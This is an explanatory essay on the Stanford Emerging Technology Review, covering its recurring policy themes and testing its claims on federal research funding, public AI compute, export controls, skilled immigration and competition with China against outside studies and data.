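# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review on American technology leadership: its recurring policy themes and the case for them

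## What is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, and does it make recommendations?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR, or the Review) is a report on ten fields of technology that Stanford University produces for American policymakers. Editions appeared in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Each explains in plain language how fields such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and biotechnology work, what has changed in them recently, and which questions they raise for government. Chapter 11, on themes that the ten fields share, contains most of the Review's material on what allows a country to lead in technology.

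Stanford's Hoover Institution, School of Engineering and Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence produce the Review together. Hoover is a policy research centre that Axios, in *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*, described as the "mainstream-conservative think tank leading the effort". The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists three co-chairs: Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs Hoover; Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering; and Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Hoover. Herbert Lin is director and editor in chief. The economist John B. Taylor, also of Hoover, was a fourth co-chair of the 2023 edition and of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025).

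### Origin, method and editions

In the *Foreword* to the 2023 Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the co-chairs trace the project to the year before, when senior US officials came to campus and asked what they needed to know about emerging technologies at Stanford. Nobody had a good answer, so the organisers gathered leading scholars for a day of briefings and discovered that many of the university's best scientists and engineers did not know one another. According to the Hoover Institution's transcript of the January 2024 launch in Washington, Zegart said the project began with a visit by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee at the time of the launch.

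Tenured professors lead the review of each field and present it to colleagues in a seminar. Younger researchers do much of the background work. For the first edition, eighteen postdoctoral scholars and eleven undergraduates held seventy-five interviews with faculty from thirty departments and drafted background material. The web page for the 2025 cross-cutting chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review repeats two of these numbers, so that chapter may rest largely on the first round of interviews. By 2026 the co-chairs counted more than a hundred scholars across forty departments and research institutes. They say they offer a view from Stanford, not *the* view, and note that faculty who took part may disagree with some of the text. The interviews are good evidence of what researchers run into in their own work, but weaker evidence of what a given policy would do for the country.

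The report is one part of a larger teaching effort. According to the foreword of the 2026 edition, SETR experts spent the previous year briefing officials in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. The team also ran multi-day boot camps for congressional staff on AI, biotechnology and emerging technology in general, and held roundtables for chief executives, journalists, state and local leaders, and European officials. Axios reported that one reason for this work was a warning from John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, that an annual report would not be enough to keep policymakers up to date.

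Stanford launched the first edition on 14 November 2023, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023). According to the Hoover Institution, the 2025 edition debuted in Washington on 25 February 2025, and the 2026 edition followed on 28 January 2026 with an event in the US Capitol. The review's team explains on its website that there was no 2024 edition because it postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. The delay makes sense for a report meant for officials to use, since many readers of a late 2024 edition would have been about to leave their posts. The 2026 edition covers developments up to December 2025.

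Every edition has included chapters on nine fields, though some have been renamed: AI, biotechnology, cryptography, energy, materials science, neuroscience, robotics, semiconductors and space. The tenth field was nuclear technologies in 2023, lasers in 2025 and quantum technologies in 2026.

### A stated goal and some vocabulary

The Review favors American leadership in innovation. Its 2026 foreword is based on three "observations": that this leadership matters, that universities' role in it is essential and at risk, and that Stanford has an unusually good view of both. The co-chairs write that it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead the world's innovation. The 2023 foreword made the same three points and also said that policymakers need better resources for understanding technology.

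The claim about universities depends on a distinction between kinds of research. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) divides research and development (R&D) into three activities. Basic research, also called fundamental research, seeks scientific understanding without any particular application in mind. Applied research deepens that understanding with a specific problem in view. Development uses the results to build prototypes. The review warns against reading the three as a fixed sequence, because scientists working on practical problems often have to return to basic questions. It gives the example of Louis Pasteur, whose work on spoiled milk required new biology.

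Companies do plenty of applied research and development, but the co-chairs argue that only universities and national laboratories pursue basic research without regard to profit, and that only the federal government can fund it on a large scale. In AI, they see universities' lack of compute as a further obstacle. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, often counted in specialised chips. They write that "no university comes close" to the handful of companies with enough of it to develop the most sophisticated language models.

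### "Informing, not advocating"

In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs say that the review offers "no specific policy recommendations" and that this is "by design". They want it to last as a work of reference, and Washington already has plenty of reports whose recommendations were forgotten or overtaken by events. Individual professors may well hold views on policy, and some write about it or advise on it, but the mission of the collective report is "informing, not advocating". The 2023 foreword also declines to make recommendations, for the same reason, but doesn't use that phrase.

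Chapter 11 is harder to reconcile with this. In the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the section on talent concludes that the United States "urgently needs" to improve its education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), provide better pathways for skilled immigrants to remain in the country, and invest more in human capital. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) contains the same sentence. A few pages later, both editions cite an "urgent need for clarification and reform" in the rules that affect international research. The concern is that export controls, the legal limits on selling or sharing technology with foreigners, have begun to blur into fundamental research and scare scientists away from foreign colleagues.

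A defender of the foreword would emphasize the word "specific". The sentence on talent mentions no visa category, annual quota, bill or sum of money. A member of Congress who agreed with every word would still have to write the whole policy. On this reading, the Review suggests a general direction for policy and leaves the means to others, which is roughly what a primer should do.

The objection is that people can disagree about the direction of a policy itself. Whether more skilled foreigners should stay in the United States is a live political question, and using the phrase "urgently needs" takes a side on it. The foreword's promise mostly holds if only choosing a specific policy counts as a recommendation, but it fails if taking a side counts too.

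The 2023 edition came close to making a recommendation even in the narrow sense. Its chapter 11 called it "crucial" to establish a better pathway to permanent residence, upon graduation, for PhD students on student visas. This specifies who should benefit, when, and what legal status they should get, but not the mechanism. It is still much closer to a bill than anything on immigration in the later editions. By 2026 the corresponding passage had become a warning that the country loses teaching and research talent if it does not offer such students a clear route to stay.

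### How chapter 11 is organised

The chapter with these statements has changed shape twice. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Executive Summary* (2023) numbers twelve themes, in a single list:

- the different risks of moving too fast and too slowly
- the central role of ideas and human talent
- the government's shrinking part in driving and funding innovation
- the spread of new technologies around the world
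- synergies between technologies
- the winding path from research to application
- the strengths and weaknesses of democracies and autocracies
- the difficulty of anticipating the speed of change
- the nontechnical factors behind success and failure
- the role of universities
- the need for long-term government R&D
- cybersecurity

The 2025 edition kept all twelve themes and added two. One is "frontier bias", the habit of paying attention to the newest inventions and overlooking older ones that may matter more. The other concerns optimism, pessimism and realism in technology policy. The edition grouped the fourteen themes into eight observations about how technologies evolve and six factors that help or hinder innovation. It also gave the theme of moving too fast or too slowly its present name, the Goldilocks challenge.

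The 2026 edition groups its themes into four categories. "Governance and geopolitics" covers the Goldilocks challenge, the worldwide spread of technology, the role of government, and political regimes. "Innovation pathways" covers the unpredictability of progress, nonscientific influences, hype, frontier bias, and synergies. "Human capital and knowledge ecosystems" covers talent, universities, and the structure of research funding. "Infrastructure for innovation" covers cybersecurity and two new themes, technical standards and manufacturing. The total rose only to fifteen because the edition also merged two older themes, nonlinear paths and sudden breakthroughs, into one.

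Standards and manufacturing are therefore recent additions, while talent, universities, research funding, rivalry with authoritarian states and the pace of change were included from the start. Public compute has never been a cross-cutting theme. The 2023 edition mentions it in passing, where it states that even large coalitions of top research universities cannot train a large language model from scratch.

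### Description, warning, direct call

The Review mixes information with advice, so this section sorts its statements into three grades by how directly they recommend action. A description states how things are. A warning adds the harm that will follow if nothing changes. A direct call says that the country or its government should do something, usually with a verb such as "needs to" or "must". The Review does not label its statements this way, and some fall between two grades. The table applies the grades to five themes in the 2026 edition.

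| Theme | Grade | Wording behind the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Warning, with a general call | Federal R&D has shrunk as a share of the economy; "new funding models are needed" to bring inventions to market |
| Skilled immigration | Direct call | The country "urgently needs" better pathways for skilled immigrants to remain |
| Public compute | Mostly description | National compute resources are a lever of geopolitical influence; universities cannot match the largest companies |
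| Competition with China | Warning | Without "swift and ambitious actions" the United States risks falling behind in biotechnology |
| Pace of change | Warning | Moving too fast can provoke a backlash, and moving too slowly can forfeit the advantages of being first; no rule for choosing between them |

Research funding is the hardest case to classify. The 2025 edition had a headline takeaway that sustaining American innovation "requires long-term government R&D investments" with steady priorities, which is effectively a recommendation. In the 2026 edition, that takeaway is replaced by an explicit request for new ways to fund inventions through the valley of death, the stage between showing that an invention works and selling it at a viable cost, when money often runs out. The complaint about unsteady government funding still appears in the body of the chapter, and the foreword contains a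 warning that universities' role as the engine of innovation is at risk and "there is no plan B".

The executive summary of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes "sizeable national compute resources" as one of several levers by which nations shape the global rules for AI. This is a description, though it clearly implies that such resources are worth having. The foreword also expresses concern about research drifting toward commercial interests. The materials science team comes closest to making a request when it writes that future progress "requires" access to more computational power. The main American scheme for public compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares compute, data and AI tools with researchers and students. Chapter 11 of the 2026 version does not mention it. At the January 2024 launch, Zegart, a co-chair of the Review,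 introduced Senator Todd Young as a co-sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR, and called the subject "very important". Her remark is evidence of her own view and should not count as a recommendation of the Review.

The Review's warnings about China support different policies. In biotechnology, it warns about the United States moving too slowly. On semiconductors, it acknowledges in the executive summary that efforts to contain China constrain it in the short term, but predicts that they will push China toward a technology base less dependent on the West and so less open to Western pressure. In the foreword, it warns against naivety about Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft, but also calls scientific cooperation with China "essential" for reducing shared risks. The Review gives reasons to compete harder and reasons to doubt containment, but doesn't rank them.

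The passage on pace shows why the verb alone doesn't determine how strong a recommendation is. In 2023 the team wrote that policy measures are "often needed" to steer between moving too fast and too slow. In 2025 the measures were "often necessary", and in 2026 they "must address" both dangers. The wording became stronger, but the passage still gives no test for telling when a technology is moving too quickly. Rice was more definite when speaking for herself. Axios reported that after the first edition she told reporters regulation has a role, but cautioned against regulating too soon and against limits that adversaries would not accept for themselves.

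Where a statement appears also affects how many policymakers will see it. The call on skilled immigration, the plainest of the five, is in the body text of chapter 11. The key takeaways at the start of that section, which busy readers are most likely to see, emphasize investment in human capital and do not mention immigration. The short list of takeaways on the Hoover Institution's page for the 2026 edition does not mention it either. That list features the Goldilocks challenge, frontier bias and competition with China in biotechnology.

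## What is its case for public money in university research and computing?

The case begins with how long basic research takes to become useful. Chapter 11 of the 2026 Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives several examples. Mathematicians worked on number theory for decades before it became the foundation of modern cryptography. University research in the 1940s led to magnetic resonance imaging, but the first medical scanners took another thirty years. In the 1960s, academics studied simple artificial neural networks called perceptrons. They abandoned this work after about a decade, and the idea returned much later as deep learning.

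University scientists also publish what they find, so anyone can build on it. The Review credits this openness with speeding up discovery, and cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of the algorithms in use today came from outside industrial research. But openness makes it hard for funders to keep the profits from the work. The co-chairs write in the foreword that investors reasonably expect a return, so they prefer shorter-term research that leads to a product.

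Company laboratories such as Bell Labs and IBM's Watson research centre once filled some of this gap by advancing basic science, but most corporate research today is applied, proprietary and closed to outsiders. Federal laboratories mostly work on the missions of the departments that run them. Chapter 11 concludes that neither kind of laboratory can replace universities. The foreword groups national laboratories with universities, and its argument would justify public money for both.

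That leaves the federal government to pay. Federal funding also supports training, because students learn research by doing it. The Conversation's *Congress is failing to deliver on its promise* (2024), by the director of a university data consortium, reports that federal grants paid wages to about 122,500 people at the consortium's member universities in 2022. More than half were students or trainees.

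The Review's most familiar example is Google, which grew out of a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, to Stanford professors who were studying digital libraries in 1993. The web had about a hundred sites at the time, and no investor could have predicted how much the work would be worth. The example is good evidence that a public grant can lead to a very large company, but weaker evidence about how much the public should spend. The co-chairs picked it because it succeeded, and a fair test would also count the grants that led to nothing. Private investors also paid for most of the work of turning the research into a company.

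### Unstable budgets and the valley of death

Doctoral projects last for years, but Congress sets science budgets annually. Chapter 11 warns that frequent shifts in funding disrupt research and push scientists into other jobs. In 2023, for example, Congress gave the NSF more than $1 billion in supplemental money that it did not repeat in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. The agency's total funding fell by over $800 million in one year, and the federation expected hundreds fewer research awards.

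The valley of death is a funding gap that comes later in an invention's life. Research grants usually stop once the inventor has proved feasibility, but the first units are expensive because the firm makes so few of them, and customers balk at the price. Costs would fall with volume and experience, so the firm needs outside money to reach the scale at which it could support itself. The Review suggests bridge funding from government, banks or other sources, though it admits that it is hard to tell a promising invention from one that will never be viable. It also warns that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, may buy firms that fail to cross the gap.

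The case for public money to help inventions through the "valley of death" between research and the market is separate from the case for funding basic research. The stronger justification is that some technologies, such as new ways of producing energy, have benefits to society too large for their first backers to capture. It is not enough to argue that investors ignore work without a foreseeable profit, because an invention at this stage has a foreseeable product and perhaps a foreseeable profit.

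Chapter 11 describes one new funding model, the focused research organisation, a nonprofit that pays a team of scientists and engineers to build and test a prototype quickly. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that supports such teams, received $50 million from donors in 2023 to start two of them. That could pay for a convincing prototype, but not a first factory. The Review says a state-of-the-art chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars.

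### Checking the funding figures

The Review's headline statistic is that federal R&D fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2022. Both numbers match the official series in *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), published by NCSES, the NSF's statistical centre. The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year. The series begins in 1953 at 0.71 percent and peaks in 1964, when the government was developing missiles and preparing to send astronauts to the Moon. Measured from 1953, the decline is small.

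The federal share had already fallen to 0.66 percent of GDP by 2000. It rose to 0.87 percent in 2009, then fell to an estimated 0.62 percent in 2023. Between 1964, the height of the space race, and 2023, business R&D tripled from 0.86 to 2.59 percent of GDP, and total American R&D rose from 2.79 to 3.43 percent.

The co-chairs answer that businesses fund research with commercial prospects, so their money cannot replace public money for basic science. That is a fair reply, but their statistic covers all federal R&D, including the engineering of rockets and weapons, so a fall in the total does not show how much basic research in universities has lost. Another NCSES series excludes development. On that measure, federal funding rose from $78 billion in 2010 to $85 billion in 2022, while its share of all American research funding fell from 45 to 34 percent because business spending grew faster.

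Chapter 11 of the Review puts the federal share of academic R&D funding at 55 percent in 2023, after a decade of decline. Academic R&D from all sources grew by 11.2 percent that year to $108.8 billion, so the federal government provided about $60 billion. Because the total grew quickly, federal funding may have risen even as its share fell. Universities still depend on federal money, since no other funder could quickly replace $60 billion a year. The Review adds that recent cuts have probably reduced the total after 2023.

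The foreword states that basic research spending is rising six times faster in China than in the United States, though China started from a much smaller base and still spends less. The co-chairs project that China will overtake the United States by the end of the decade, while chapter 11 gives a longer window, "within a decade". The foreword's projection extends the growth rates of 2012 to 2024 and leaves out the cuts the administration proposed for 2026. China would overtake the United States sooner if those cuts took effect, and later if its own spending growth slowed.

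### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 paid for semiconductor factories and chip research, and it also set out large increases for general science, which CSIS's *A Look at the Science-Related Portions of CHIPS+* puts at around $200 billion. Congress appropriated the chip money, so agencies could spend it, but it only authorised the science money, which set a target and left later Congresses to provide the funds each year.

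According to chapter 11, the Act authorised about $53 billion for basic research, but Congress provided only $39 billion. These figures closely resemble those for the Act's semiconductor funding. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), reports that Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39.0 billion for factory incentives. If the Review's figures are for semiconductor funding, they describe money that Congress did provide, mostly for building factories.

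The $39 billion could also be two years of appropriations for the three science agencies whose funding targets the Act set: the NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The bold vision of the CHIPS and Science Act*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, puts their 2023 target at $22.4 billion and their actual funding at $19.6 billion. For 2024, the federation puts the target at $26.8 billion, and *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, from AAU, an association of research universities, puts the shortfall at about $7.5 billion. That implies 2024 funding of about $19.3 billion and a two-year total of about $39 billion.

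| What the figures cover | Authorised target | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| The Review's description, "basic research" | About $53 billion | $39 billion |
| Semiconductor programmes | Not comparable | $52.7 billion, including $39.0 billion for factories |
| Three science agencies, 2023 and 2024 | About $49 billion | About $39 billion |

The Review's $39 billion may therefore be right for science, but its $53 billion does not match the targets for those two years. It is safer to say that the three agencies received about a fifth less than the Act's targets. The NSF had the largest shortfall. Axios' *Congress misses the mark on science and tech funding* (2024) reports that it received $9.06 billion in 2024 against a target of $15.6 billion. So the co-chairs' larger complaint, that the promised growth in basic research never came, holds even though their numbers are muddled.

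Since then the debate has moved from missed increases to cuts. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut R&D at some agencies by as much as half, according to *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The Review's foreword mentions proposed reductions at both the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Congress did not accept cuts of that size for 2026, and kept the NSF a little below $9 billion and the NIH close to its previous level. But even cuts that are only proposed make it harder for laboratories to plan, which supports the Review's point about stability.

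### Evidence on the returns

Stories like Google's cannot show what would have happened without the grant. Economists try to address this by studying changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the research was or how well the economy was doing.

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated those returns for the whole American economy. They used the postwar budget history of five agencies, including the NSF and the NIH, to identify large changes in R&D appropriations that the state of the economy did not cause. Increases in nondefence R&D raised business productivity, though only after many years. The estimated return was 150 to 300 percent, meaning that each extra dollar of accumulated public R&D added $1.50 to $3 to annual output. They found no comparably clear effect from defence R&D. This matters for the 1964 comparison because much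 of the money at the peak went to defence.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used quirks in how the NIH ranks grant applications to measure how its funding affects private patenting. These quirks gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to between two and three additional patents by private companies. This is evidence against the worry that public science merely displaces work that companies would have done anyway.

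Together, the two studies support the Review's case better than its own examples do, but neither shows how much to spend. The first relies on a limited number of budget episodes and estimates an average return over several decades, so the next dollar might earn less. It also covers federal R&D outside universities, including in companies. The second counts patents, which vary enormously in value. ITIF's estimate that a 20 percent cut in federal R&D would cost the economy up to almost $1.5 trillion deserves less weight than either study, because it comes from a model that assumes a relationship between R&D and growth, and the $1.5 trillion figure uses China's pace of growth as the benchmark.

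Some critics want more public money but would spend it differently. Atkinson (2026), in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5*, argues that American policy puts too much into basic science and too little into engineering and applied research, and that it involves industry too little. He wants federal research to serve strategically important industries and directly benefit firms in the United States. His objection points to a weakness in the Review's argument. If university research is valuable partly because it is open, Chinese companies can use the results too, and American taxpayers may fairly ask why the United States should pay for it. The Review's best answer is that universities also produce trained people and hands-on skill, which spread less easily than published papers, but this answer works only if those people stay in the country.

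Stanford has a stake in this argument. It receives federal research grants, its professors supplied the interviews, and it has profited from the results. For example, it took shares in Google in exchange for a licence to the original search patent. The co-chairs present the companies that Stanford people have founded as evidence of the university's unusual vantage point, but those companies are also a reason to want outside evidence. Stanford's interest may help explain why the foreword measures decline from the highest year on record, though it does not make the argument wrong.

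### Can public computing power close the gap?

In AI, the Review's concern about research money extends to whether universities can afford computing hardware. The foreword compares two purchases from 2024. Princeton, one of the richest universities in the world, drew on its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million. Meta planned to have 350,000 of the same chips, more than a thousand times as many, by the end of the year, at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

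The co-chairs fear that people outside the leading companies will find it harder to examine models for weaknesses as a result. They also point to where young researchers take jobs. The Review's chapter on AI reports that 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20 percent went into academia and under 1 percent into government. Even if academia's share fell, the number entering it could hold steady if universities trained more PhDs overall. Besides compute, the chapter mentions that industry offers much higher pay, faster decisions and fewer rules. A national computing programme would not narrow the pay gap.

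The main public response is NAIRR, which began as an NSF-led pilot in January 2024. Researchers whose proposals succeed receive time on publicly funded supercomputers, or cloud credits, data and software that companies have contributed. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, and the NSF has moved to establish an operations centre that would turn it into a lasting programme.

The AI chapter describes $2.6 billion over six years as "authorized for appropriation" for NAIRR under the CREATE AI Act of 2025. This makes the money sound more settled than it was, since the Act, which members of the House introduced in March 2025, was still a bill when the 2026 edition went to press. Passing it would only set a funding target for later Congresses, as the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act did, and would not guarantee the money.

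If Congress fully funded NAIRR, it would receive about $0.43 billion a year. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, that is as much as $740 billion, or roughly 1,700 times NAIRR's annual funding. Some of this money goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services, but even if only half were for AI, the ratio would be over 800 to one.

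No plausible public budget will let universities match these companies. At the price Princeton paid, a year of NAIRR money, $0.43 billion, would buy about 14,000 chips if none of it went to buildings, electricity or staff. The Review's AI chapter cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of early 2023, on about 25,000 chips of an older and slower type. The 14,000 chips might therefore support one training run of that kind, several years behind the frontier, with none left for other projects. Divided among 800 projects, they come to about 18 each.

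Eighteen chips are enough for a good deal of worthwhile science. A research group could run many open-weight models, probe them for vulnerabilities, adapt them to a field such as medicine, or train small models from scratch to learn how training works. This would allow much of the independent scrutiny that the co-chairs want, but not scrutiny of the most capable closed models. Developers don't release the trained parameters of those models, so outside researchers would need permission to inspect them, however many chips they had.

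## How does it connect talent, immigration and competition with China?

Open research helps foreign competitors as well as American firms, so the Stanford Emerging Technology Review treats technological leadership as something a country has to keep renewing. Chapter 11 of the 2026 edition sums this up as "Winning isn't winning anymore." It argues that a country could once dominate a technology for a long time, but that countries now compete continuously and an advantage "rarely, if ever" lasts.

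Technology spreads in several ways. Companies sell worldwide, license their designs and manufacture abroad. Programmers share open-source code, and foreign engineers take products apart to see how they work. Some competitors also steal technology, and the chapter puts the cost of stolen American intellectual property at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Most of the other ways are ordinary and legal, so even perfect security would not stop the spread.

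### What export controls can buy

The Review accepts that export controls on key components can prolong an American monopoly, though not indefinitely. The delay gives officials time to prepare for when others have the technology too. The Review objects that "buying time becomes an end unto itself" while officials neglect policies that could renew the lead, such as targeted immigration reform, which would bring more of the world's best researchers to American universities and companies. The chapter does not explain why immigration comes first, but one good reason is that a trained engineer can start work on arrival, while a ten-year-old who gets better mathematics lessons this year will not finish a doctorate until the 2040s.

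Speaking for herself in a March 2025 broadcast, co-chair Amy Zegart said that Cold War controls tried to deny technology to adversaries, while today's controls only delay them (Hoover Institution, 2025). She said "we don't know yet" whether the controls on chips have worked against China or backfired.

The Review allows for exceptions where a technology needs great scale, a lot of capital or scarce materials. Countries that want nuclear weapons, for example, have usually struggled to get fissile material, not knowledge. Large language models are another exception, because only a few companies can afford to build the leading ones. The 2025 Stanford Emerging Technology Review instead described these companies' dominance as typical of any new technology. If cost is the reason, the exception could last after the technology stops being new, for as long as the leading models stay expensive to build.

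The chapter's own example of chipmaking suggests that such exceptions can last for decades. In the 1990s, American national laboratories made the main breakthroughs in using extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML licensed the technology and is still the only firm that can make the machines, which cost $200 million or more each. So the technology left American hands but then stopped spreading. Reuters' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had helped to build a Chinese prototype, which produced the light but had not yet made working chips. If China does break the monopoly, those engineers will have played a large part.

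### Democracies, autocracies and the Nature Index

The Review lists advantages for both democracies and autocracies. Democracies offer the rule of law, a free flow of people and ideas, and the freedom to choose a research topic and fail at it. Autocracies can punish failure and push scientists towards safe subjects, but they can also fund a priority for many years without worrying about profits or elections. The chapter adds that Chinese AI developers have access to far more personal data than Western ones. It does not measure how much any of these advantages matters.

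The 2025 edition described the CHIPS and Science Act as an attempt to gain some benefits of central direction while keeping democratic values. It also reported the objection that governments are bad at picking winners. The 2026 chapter omits this passage, though its criticism of unsteady science budgets concerns the same democratic weakness.

The foreword is more partisan and calls freedom "the fertile soil of innovation", but it then cites evidence that fits poorly with this claim. It says that Chinese contributions to the Nature Index, which tracks eighty-two leading science journals, passed American ones for the first time in 2024. Its source, however, is a *Nature* article from 19 May 2023 that used data for 2022. China therefore took the lead earlier than the foreword says, and the mistake understates the co-chairs' case.

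The index covers only selected journals in the natural sciences. China was strongest in chemistry and the physical sciences, while the United States still led in the life sciences at that point. A count of papers also does not show which country produced the most important ideas. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these numbers that an autocracy cannot do a great deal of good science. A more defensible concern is that China still struggles to give young researchers the freedom and patience they need to become exceptional, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times.

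### Schools, defence and tacit knowledge

The Review's argument about talent begins with American schools. In 2022, 7 percent of American teenagers reached the top level of an international mathematics test, compared with 12 percent in Canada and 41 percent in Singapore. In 2024, 29 percent of the high school graduates who took the ACT, a college admissions test, met its mathematics benchmark. The country trains about 20,000 new science and mathematics teachers a year, down from 31,000 a decade ago.

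These poor results don't by themselves prove a shortage of future scientists. The United States has roughly four million fifteen-year-olds, so 7 percent is about 280,000 people, many times the number in Singapore. The stronger argument is that a rich country with weak average results is wasting ability and has compensated by recruiting from abroad. Business Report puts the foreign share of American STEM doctorates at nearly 44 percent in 2023.

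Even the defence industry, where many jobs require citizenship, relies on immigrants. The chapter cites an estimate of about 110,000 foreign-born STEM graduates in the industry, 85 percent of them naturalised citizens. AAU gives a similar figure of about 113,000 foreign-born college graduates working on projects funded by the Defense Department in 2020. Most of these workers could do this work only because an earlier immigration system let them stay long enough to become citizens, which supports the Review's emphasis on permanent residence.

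The chapter also reports that about 50,000 software and technology jobs in aerospace and defence were unfilled in 2025, but this figure is weaker because its source is a McKinsey article from July 2022.

The chapter also argues that scientists need to work with foreigners in person because of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn beside experts and cannot get from published papers. A visiting researcher may know which promising experiments failed, or how to calibrate an unreliable machine. Stanford's faculty stressed this repeatedly in their interviews. In the same broadcast as Zegart, the historian Niall Ferguson drew on Chris Miller's book *Chip War* to say that the Soviet Union stole all the semiconductors it needed and still could not build good computers. He was arguing that export controls were not what held the Soviets back, but his example also suggests that stolen hardware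 is of limited use to people who lack the skill to make it.

But if American scientists gain the most tacit knowledge by working beside Chinese colleagues, those colleagues gain the most from them too, including things the United States might prefer to keep to itself.

### The scalpel and the meat axe

The Review's foreword warns about Chinese espionage, and chapter 11 calls fears of foreign appropriation "not without foundation". But the Review favors a narrow response, a "surgical scalpel" that removes the serious risks rather than a "meat axe" that cuts off collaboration in general.

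Some evidence suggests that broad measures do harm. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to the prosecution of academics. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

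The Review's scalpel metaphor calls for precise restrictions, but the Review doesn't name any fields, institutions or kinds of partnership that should be off limits. Almost everyone in this debate would claim to want precise restrictions, but they still disagree about how much research is dangerous. In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* brought together experts who differ on whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science.

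### Does skilled immigration increase innovation?

The Review's main statistic is that immigrant graduates receive patents at twice the rate of native-born Americans. It comes from *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?* (2010), by Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle, who used a 2003 survey of college graduates. They traced the gap mainly to fields of study, because immigrants are much more likely to have degrees in science and engineering. They also compared American states between 1940 and 2000 and found that when immigrant graduates' share of a state's population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 percent. So immigrants add to innovation, but largely because of what they studied, and a policy that admitted graduates regardless of field would probably achieve less.

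In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues (2022) studied how immigrant inventors affect their collaborators' work. Immigrants made up 16 percent of American inventors in their data and produced 23 percent of patents. To estimate how much inventors help each other, the team measured how collaborators' output changed when an inventor died young. It fell much further after the death of an immigrant than after the death of a native. Counting these spillovers, the team credited immigrants with 36 percent of American innovation. However, the effect of losing an established partner may not show what one more newcomer would add.

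The evidence least favourable to the Review comes from the lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers for a limited time. The government draws lots when applications exceed the quota. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, compared firms that won and lost the draws for 2006 and 2007. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a firm's patents, and the new workers largely displaced other workers the firm would have employed.

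Chance decided which firms won visas, so this study has the cleanest design of the three. But the draws covered only applications that arrived as the quota filled, and universities are exempt from the quota. The study therefore shows that one more ordinary H-1B worker adds little to patenting at a typical firm, but it doesn't show what a new professor or doctoral student would add to a laboratory. Together, the studies support the Review's call for "targeted" immigration reform much more than they support a general increase in visas.

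### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models alarmed American investors in January 2025, is the foreword's main evidence that foreign talent no longer flows to the United States by default. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. They found institutional affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

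A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with careers entirely in China was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271 (53.5 percent).

The method has weaknesses. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, reports that author profiles commonly list dozens of institutions, many with no connection to the author. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that mix-ups are especially common with Chinese names, citing one profile with 19,030 publications. Zegart and Johnston's data seem to have the same problem. Their list of American affiliations includes a children's hospital, Pfizer and a cancer centre. Their data also place Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts of his life say he studied and worked in China.

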